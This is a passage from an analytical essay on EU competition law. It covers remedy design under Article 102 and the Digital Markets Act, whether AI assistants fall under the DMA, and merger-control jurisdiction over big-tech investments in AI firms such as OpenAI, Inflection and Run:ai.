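Ibáñez Colomo had already answered the argument about speed in 2021, when he wrote that proving an infringement is an "amuse-bouche" compared with redesigning a product or changing how a company makes money. In his view, a law that skips the proof leaves the hard part untouched. He understates how long it takes to prove a case. Google's rivals waited almost seven years for a decision, although the Commission spent part of that time negotiating possible remedies with Google. The DMA removes much of this delay, but not the difficulty of designing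 a remedy, which competition authorities now face as well.

### Competition law becomes regulation

Traditional antitrust remedies require companies to stop doing something, such as fixing prices or demanding exclusivity, and need little supervision afterwards. In *Remedies in EU antitrust law* (2025), Ibáñez Colomo contrasts them with orders that need constant supervision, such as a duty to supply rivals on fair terms or to redesign a search page. He attributes the shift towards such orders mainly to the authorities' own priorities. They have chosen to concentrate on digital and network industries, where one company often controls something that all the others need, and ordering it to stop its conduct rarely solves the problem. Authorities therefore end up acting as regulators, without always having the powers, staff or expertise. Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the Commission enforces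 Articles 101 and 102, was written for the simpler kind of case.

The Commission has tried to avoid the difficulty with what Ibáñez Colomo calls a "principles-based" approach. In *Google Shopping* it ordered Google to treat rival services equally and let Google decide how. Google separated its shopping service from the rest of its business and let rivals bid for places in the shopping box at the top of the results. It then changed the design several times after talks with the Commission. Those talks followed no formal procedure, and outsiders could not comment on them.

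This kind of delegation is attractive because Google knows its own search engine best, but Google also has a strong incentive to choose the interpretation that burdens it least. The Commission, which never opened proceedings for non-compliance, has no power to declare formally that a company has done enough to comply. In November 2025 a German court awarded damages to two price-comparison services, partly for the years after the 2017 decision, on the basis that Google had never properly complied. Ibáñez Colomo concluded in *Google AdTech* (2025) that the approach had failed. The damages award is good evidence for this, since it shows that the uncertainty can hurt the company the flexibility was meant to help.

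#### Should a remedy restore competition?

According to Ritz, Wünschmann and von Schreitter (2025) in *Fixing the fix?*, a study of 20 years of EU antitrust remedies found that fewer than half achieved their intended effect. The intended effect is itself disputed. *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, which the study's researchers published with Wolters Kluwer, cites Ibáñez Colomo among those who disagree about what it means to end an infringement. After the *Microsoft* decision of 2004, the competition commissioner Neelie Kroes said she wanted to see a significant drop in the company's market share. Ibáñez Colomo thinks this is the wrong measure because a remedy should give rivals a fair chance to win customers, even though they may still lose.

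For the same reason, he doubts that the law allows "restorative" remedies, which would recreate the competition that existed before the abuse. *Can restorative remedies be imposed in EU antitrust law?* (2025) relies on *AKZO*, a case about a chemicals maker that cut its prices selectively to take customers from a smaller rival. The Court accepted an order that let the rival try to win those customers back but did not reassign them. Ibáñez Colomo concedes that stopping the abuse may achieve little in a market that tips quickly towards one firm. But he worries that authorities already struggle with ordinary remedies in digital markets, and that they would need a principled reason for restoring competition in one case and not in another.

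One reader, Stavros Makris, objected that practical difficulty was no legal excuse and suggested amending the regulation to require authorities to "restore competition". Another, Jan Blockx, pointed out that the regulation already lets the Commission break up a company, which seems to go beyond stopping its conduct. Ibáñez Colomo replied that a break-up is lawful only as a way to bring the infringement effectively to an end.

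His distinction is less clear when the harm outlasts the conduct. Lithuania's railway company removed a stretch of track in a key corridor, and one of the remedies the Commission identified was to rebuild it. Rebuilding the track would restore the old situation, but without new track or an equivalent route, the removal would continue to exclude rivals.

#### A procedure for designing remedies

In September 2025 the Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in advertising technology, the software that matches advertisers with websites. This time it went beyond stating a principle and asked Google to propose a remedy, while keeping the right to specify one itself and signalling that it might break up the business. Ibáñez Colomo welcomed this as a procedure for remedies separate from the finding of an infringement. He wanted the Commission to conduct it in the open, test the proposals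 with the companies affected, and write the procedure into Regulation 1/2003, or at least into its own internal manual.

In the more detailed version in his article on remedies, the Commission would publish a draft and invite comments, the company could then propose a less burdensome alternative, and the Commission would give its reasons in the final decision. His two models are the commitments procedure, in which a company offers binding promises to close a case, and Article 8 of the DMA, which lets the Commission specify how a gatekeeper must comply. So although he criticised the DMA for skipping the analysis of harm, he thinks competition law should learn from how the DMA handles remedies.

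### Where AI fits

The Digital Markets Act does not list AI models as a core platform service. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, explains in a white paper that a company cannot become a gatekeeper through its AI products alone unless they fit an existing category, such as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants. Commentators disagree about whether to interpret those categories more broadly or amend the law.

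"Virtual assistant" is the most natural fit. Lawmakers added the category after the Commission's 2020 proposal, when the obvious examples were Siri and Alexa. The DMA defines it as software that processes requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books taxis or orders groceries would probably meet this definition, but one that only writes text probably wouldn't. If a gatekeeper's assistant were designated, the ban on self-preferencing would cover the prominence it gives to products, so it could no longer favour the gatekeeper's own shop when a user asks what to buy.

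When the Commission reviewed the DMA in April 2026, it had not designated any virtual assistant. Respondents to its consultation had asked it to apply the DMA fully to AI and cloud computing. The Commission concluded that the law did not need amending, but promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants and whether the DMA's duties need updating for AI. AI features inside a designated service, such as Google Search, are already covered. The DMA also has a rule on combining personal data, which the Commission has raised with gatekeepers that use such data to train AI models. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, on which many AI developers depend.

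No DMA designation of an AI service had been reported by early December 2026. ChatGPT has come closest. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law about risks such as illegal content and election interference. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think a DMA designation as a search engine "no longer looks far-fetched", though they call the DMA's test heavier. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, well over the DMA's threshold of 45 million. But it launched that function only in late 2024, so it may not yet have the three years of user numbers that trigger the presumption. If it doesn't, the Commission would have to use a market investigation to show that ChatGPT should be designated.

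#### Rival assistants on Android

The DMA already applies to AI through its duties on operating systems and search. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do for rival AI services, and on 16 July it adopted binding measures. Android users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice, as they can with "Hey Google", and let it act inside other apps (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The measures cover 11 Android features (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). A second decision makes AI chatbots with search functions eligible for anonymised Google search data, at a price set by a formula. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, and Android users will get the changes from July 2027.

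The proceedings took less than six months, whereas Enel X waited more than six years for the *Android Auto* judgment. But Google's duty to open Android had applied since March 2024, so users of rival assistants will have waited more than three years to benefit from it. Supporters of the DMA can point out that the Commission saved years because it did not have to prove any harm, but critics can point out that the duty still needed detailed technical rules before it meant much for AI, as Ibáñez Colomo had predicted for Article 6 in general.

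The process also resembled the one he wants for competition law, with a published draft and a period for comments. Bruegel's *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) praised the draft as well targeted. The final version was looser. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) finds that it kept nearly all the features but made five subject to a certification scheme that Google will run. That gives Google back some of the discretion that caused trouble in *Google Shopping*, so the scheme's effect will depend largely on how closely the Commission supervises it.

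#### New rules now, or later?

The case for new rules on AI starts from the gatekeepers' existing advantages. A group of EU regulators set up under the DMA warns that gatekeepers are building AI into their products while controlling cloud services and data that other developers need, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. If users settle on the assistant that comes with their phone, an Article 102 case may end too late to matter. Those who would wait can reply that fixed duties work only when lawmakers know which conduct is harmful, and that AI products change faster than the law. The Commission says it may rely on competition law for new practices, as it did when Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp. Tech Policy Press' *Of Hope, Reality and the EU Digital Markets Act* doubts that rules on conduct can disperse a platform owner's power at all, which supports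 structural measures more than waiting.

Ibáñez Colomo has written about several of the underlying questions: whether fixed duties can make a concentrated market competitive, who should have to justify intervention, and how authorities should design remedies. But his 2021 article and posts on the DMA predate ChatGPT, and his 2025 work on remedies draws on search, advertising and older industries. What follows is an inference from his arguments, because none of these works considers whether an AI assistant should be a core platform service or whether the EU needs new rules for AI.

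In 2021 Ibáñez Colomo wrote that regulating a natural monopoly is harder when nobody fully understands the technology, which is a reason to wait before regulating. ChatGPT's growth in search also fits his prediction that competition would come from technological change. ChatGPT reached most of its users through its own website and app, without special access to Google's products. An assistant that has to work inside other apps on a phone needs such access, and the DMA already applies there. The case for entirely new duties is therefore weaker than the case for enforcing the existing ones.

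If the EU legislates, his comparison with telecoms suggests an alternative to extending the DMA. A regulator would first have to show that a particular AI market, such as assistants on phones, is unlikely to become competitive on its own. It could then impose duties suited to that market, but would have to lift them once competition law was enough. This would be slower than designating companies by numerical thresholds, but a company dominant in AI today would not stay under special rules after losing its lead.

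## Merger control and large technology firms' investments in AI companies

Merger control can work faster than Article 102 because the Commission can stop a technology company from buying an AI developer before the purchase affects the market. But the Commission can review only deals that are concentrations and involve companies with enough turnover, and several well-known AI deals have failed to meet one of these conditions.

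### Control and turnover

A deal is a concentration when it gives the buyer control, meaning the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over another company. A buyer usually gains control with a majority of the votes. A smaller stake can be enough if it comes with a veto over the budget, the business plan or senior appointments. The Commission's 2008 notice on jurisdiction adds that economic dependence can contribute to control, for example when an investor also has a very important long-term supply contract with the company.

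For turnover, there are two alternative tests:

| | Main test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| Combined worldwide turnover | Over €5 billion | Over €2.5 billion |
| EU turnover of each of at least two companies | Over €250 million | Over €100 million |
| Turnover in each of at least three member states | No requirement | Over €100 million combined, with at least two companies over €25 million each |

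Under either test, the deal stays with national authorities if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

Microsoft or Nvidia alone easily passes the worldwide sales threshold. But a second company must also have substantial sales in the EU, and a young AI developer may have a valuable model and a strong research team but almost no sales.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

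Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by early 2025. It had no right to appoint a director, but it had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and for years it was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without telling Microsoft in advance. He was reinstated four days later, and Microsoft's part in his return led competition authorities to ask how much power it had over OpenAI.

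The European Commission announced in January 2024 that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger. That June, Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. She added that the Commission was asking about exclusivity clauses in the partnership. Articles 101 and 102 TFEU can apply to such clauses even if nobody has acquired control.

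The UK has a lower test. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy. It can review the relationship again if that influence grows into de facto control, the ability to determine the policy in practice. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, which Microsoft accepted.

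The lower test of material influence still didn't give the CMA jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The CMA had not investigated in 2019 because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time the partnership looked important, the time limit for reviewing how Microsoft first gained material influence had passed. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. After an investigation of about 15 months, it decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had not, although Microsoft had a high level of material influence.

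One reason was that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. In January 2025, during the investigation, the companies replaced much of Microsoft's exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity. Microsoft also let OpenAI build data centres with other partners. Whatever the companies' motives, these changes show that a partnership can become less likely to count as a merger while an authority is investigating it. The CMA said its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

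In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, in which Microsoft held about 27% and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26%. The foundation kept the power to appoint the board. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A 27% stake would not normally give Microsoft control under EU law unless it could block strategic decisions or count on winning shareholder votes, and the foundation's power over the board makes control harder to show.

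### Inflection and the use of Article 22

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, developer of the chatbot Pi, and took a licence to its technology, but didn't buy its shares. The Commission considered the deal a concentration because Microsoft had acquired what it needed to take over Inflection's position in the market. Companies therefore can't rely on hiring a team and licensing its work to avoid the control test.

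Inflection's turnover was too low for the deal to reach the Commission by the normal route, so seven member states asked the Commission to review it under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation. They withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina/Grail* that a national authority cannot refer a deal it has no power to review. The CMA had jurisdiction and cleared the deal the same month.

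Article 22 is often called the "Dutch clause", because the Netherlands had no merger control of its own when the EU adopted its first Merger Regulation in 1989. For years the Commission discouraged authorities from referring deals below their own thresholds. In March 2021 it reversed this policy, hoping to catch purchases of companies whose turnover did not reflect their competitive importance. It used the new policy sparingly. Apart from *Illumina/Grail*, Better Regulation lists Qualcomm's purchase of the car-chip maker Autotalks and a deal between two energy exchanges, both referred in August 2023.

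Illumina makes gene-sequencing machines, and Grail was developing a blood test for cancer. Illumina agreed to buy Grail for $8 billion in 2020, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2024), the law firm that represented Illumina in the case. The deal met no merger notification threshold in the EU or in any member state. France referred it to the Commission at the Commission's request, and five other countries joined the referral. The Commission prohibited the deal and fined Illumina €432 million for completing the purchase while the review was still open.

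On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's acceptance of the referrals, which removed the basis for everything that had followed. The General Court had thought the words "any concentration" in Article 22 were broad enough to allow the referrals. The Court of Justice also examined the provision's history and purpose. It found that Article 22 was mainly meant to help countries without merger control and to let the Commission handle deals that companies would otherwise have to notify in several countries, not to fill gaps in the turnover thresholds (GA-P, 2024).

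The Court also relied on legal certainty. Companies have to be able to work out "easily and quickly" which authority must review their deal, according to the judgment as quoted by Ashurst. If the thresholds miss important deals, the EU legislature can change them through a procedure in the Merger Regulation.

### What authorities can still do

Vestager said on the day of the judgment that the Commission would keep accepting referrals from countries with jurisdiction under their own law, TipRanks reports. Arendt's *Navigating the aftermath of the Illumina/Grail decision* names Denmark, Ireland and Italy as countries that have created that jurisdiction through call-in powers. Italy's authority can demand notification of a smaller deal up to six months after completion if it sees a concrete risk to competition and the companies meet certain turnover conditions.

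Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai tested this route. Run:ai, an Israeli company, made software that helps customers share AI chips efficiently between tasks. Nvidia plainly acquired control, but Run:ai's turnover was too low to trigger EU review. Italy called in the deal and referred it to the Commission, which accepted the case in October 2024 and cleared the deal without conditions that December.

Nvidia nonetheless asked the General Court in January 2025 to annul the Commission's acceptance of the referral, arguing that the acceptance was contrary to *Illumina/Grail*. The Commission has a good answer, since Italy had jurisdiction under its own law and the seven countries in the Inflection case did not. But a company still can't tell from its turnover whether Italy will call in its deal, so Nvidia can draw on the Court of Justice's concern with predictability. A ruling in Nvidia's favour would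 remove most of what call-in powers add to EU merger control.

Authorities can also challenge a deal after completion. In its 2023 *Towercast* judgment, about the French market for television transmission, the Court held that a merger below every threshold can still be an abuse of dominance. Thorell and Ek (2023) explain in *The Towercast Case* that the purchase must impede competition so substantially that the remaining rivals depend on the dominant firm. Strengthening a dominant position is not enough.

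*Towercast* builds on *Continental Can*, a 1973 case about a packaging company that bought a rival. Ibáñez Colomo discussed the older case on Chillin'Competition in April 2025. On his reading, only a sale of the acquired business could end the infringement, because the purchase was a single event with continuing effects. If the same applies to AI, a dominant chipmaker might have to sell a developer years after buying it. By then, the chipmaker may have merged the two companies' teams and software. This route can't be used against a buyer that isn't dominant.

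Article 14 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned concentrations in the digital sector, whatever their size, but the DMA adds no power to block them. An investment that does not give control also falls outside this duty.

New legislation could go further. Germany and Austria already review some deals based on their price, with thresholds of €400 million and €200 million respectively. Price thresholds suit AI companies better than turnover thresholds, but the target must also have substantial activities in the country. The German authority agreed that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a concentration, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

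### The new merger guidelines

The Commission has changed how it will assess the deals it does review. Its new merger guidelines, published in draft in April 2026 and adopted on 7 December, replace those of 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), they give the first guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer may want to shut down a product that could later compete with its own. They also introduce an "Innovation Shield" to reassure investors about unproblematic deals involving start-ups and research projects.

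Neither change helps the Commission review a deal like Microsoft's with OpenAI or Inflection, because guidelines cannot alter the definition of control or the thresholds. According to Mondaq, the April draft also contained a framework for assessing minority shareholdings without control. Google's existing stake in Anthropic, for instance, would still not trigger a review by itself, but if Google bought an AI company in a deal large enough for EU review, the Commission could consider whether that stake made the purchase more harmful.

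Ibáñez Colomo was due to moderate the opening panel at a Commission conference on the future of merger control in March 2026. It is hard to find anything he has written about the three AI deals, AI partnerships in general, *Towercast* or the draft guidelines. He discusses *Illumina/Grail* and killer acquisitions in *Judicial review in EU merger control* (2025), an article about how closely judges should check the Commission's decisions.

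### Questions of law and economic judgement

EU judges apply two standards of review. They decide for themselves what the law means, but they intervene in the Commission's complex economic assessments only if it has made a manifest error. They check, for example, whether its evidence is accurate, complete and capable of supporting its conclusions. Ibáñez Colomo asks whether these standards can stay separate in merger cases, where interpreting a legal term can be difficult without first analysing the market.

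His main example is *CK Telecoms*. In 2016 the Commission blocked the mobile operator Three from buying O2 in the UK, partly because the two were close competitors. The General Court annulled the decision in 2020. It reasoned that all the operators in a market with four networks compete fairly closely. The Commission therefore had to show that Three and O2 were "particularly close", because otherwise the Commission could object to almost any merger in such a market.

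The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2023. It confirmed that the Commission gets no deference on the meaning of legal terms, but held that competitors need not be particularly close. Closeness is a matter of degree and must be assessed case by case. The Commission may also rely on different factors in different cases, but the Court did not say how many factors the Commission needs or what happens when they conflict.

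Ibáñez Colomo thinks this leaves judges with two bad options. They can repeat the economic analysis themselves, which would turn them into a second competition authority, or they can ask only whether the Commission's view was reasonable. He expects most to choose the second. The Commission would then have discretion over the law in practice, even though the Court says it has none.

Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General in the case, had played down this concern, observing that the Commission had not blocked every merger between competitors. Ibáñez Colomo answers that discretion lets an authority choose which mergers to block, so a record of approvals doesn't show that the law constrains it. A reader of his post announcing the article made a better objection, questioning whether "particularly close" is a firmer boundary than "significant". Both are matters of degree, but the General Court's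 phrase, "particularly close", can at least have a definite meaning, for instance that customers of one company would consider switching only to the other.

He also sets out the case for deference, which is that in a fast-changing economy an authority may need to decide quickly and try new theories before economists agree on them. One such theory is the "ecosystem" theory, which the Commission used in 2023 to block Booking's purchase of the flight-booking company eTraveli. The Commission argued that the deal would strengthen Booking's position in hotel reservations, although eTraveli was in a different market. An authority might also widen its notion of potential competition to cover purchases of companies too young to count as competitors under the old guidelines.

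He replies that more freedom doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. Some untested theories will turn out to be wrong, and he believes the history of EU merger control shows that defeats in court have pushed the Commission to improve. This is his usual argument for authorities bound by law and expertise. Court review also limits what the new guidelines can achieve, because they bind the Commission but not the courts, which will ultimately decide whether its approach to killer acquisitions fits the Merger Regulation.

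#### Control and Article 22

The article does not apply this distinction to AI deals, so applying it here is an inference. The scope of Article 22 is clearly a question of law. Whether a country can refer a deal that it has no power to review does not depend on whether the deal involves a cancer test or a chatbot, so no market analysis is needed. The Court gave the Commission no deference on this point in *Illumina/Grail*. Ibáñez Colomo cites the judgment as an example of legal certainty prevailing, while acknowledging that the Commission's reading would have done much to fix the weaknesses of turnover thresholds.

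Control is also mostly a question of law. Companies can know in advance what "decisive influence" means, and a judge can read voting rights and vetoes in the contracts. This is less clear when the influence comes from economic dependence. To decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI through computing power, a court might have to ask whether OpenAI could realistically have found another supplier, at what cost and how soon. The CMA found no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control and had to look at how the partnership worked in practice. Courts could defer on such questions in the way Ibáñez Colomo fears. The risk is greater if the Commission starts to claim jurisdiction based on dependence, since investors would find it harder to predict which supply contracts count.

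Courts also need a decision before they can carry out a full review. The Commission announced its conclusion on OpenAI in a speech and published no reasons that a rival could have challenged in court.

### Should the EU review more AI deals?

The best argument for wider jurisdiction is that the current tests measure the wrong things at the wrong time. Turnover reflects what a company sells today, whereas a buyer of an AI developer pays for its researchers and for what its models may become. An investor may also be able to weaken competition without control, since exclusive access to a leading model, or the right to be its only cloud supplier, could be enough to hold back rivals. The CMA's missed deadline on OpenAI is good evidence that the tests can also be applied too early.

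The objection based on legal certainty is that unpredictable merger review harms companies and investors. A company that must notify a deal cannot complete it until the review ends, and an AI developer short of money for computing may not survive a long wait. Investors may also pay less for a start-up if any later sale could face an unpredictable review. The CMA took more than a year to decide that it had no jurisdiction over a partnership that was already public. Such delay is a real drawback of a flexible test, even though the companies could keep working together in the meantime.

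These arguments conflict less if the EU changes the rules openly. With a threshold based on the price of a deal, companies would know in advance when to notify, and the rules would cover some purchases of valuable developers with few sales. For investments without control, the Commission could use its 2014 proposal as a model. It would have reviewed minority stakes in competitors, suppliers or customers from about 20%, or from 5% if they came with rights such as a board seat or access to sensitive information. The EU never adopted the plan. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI would have been well above the 20% threshold, but its position before the restructuring would have been harder to classify because its influence came mainly from contracts rather than votes.

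Legislation is slow, and a fixed threshold will always miss some deals. Companies can also restructure a deal to stay below it. A power to call in deals below the threshold is a useful safeguard against that, and it is easier to reconcile with *Illumina/Grail* if the law sets a short deadline and specifies which deals may be called in. Italy's deadline of six months after completion is long for a start-up whose staff have already moved to the buyer.
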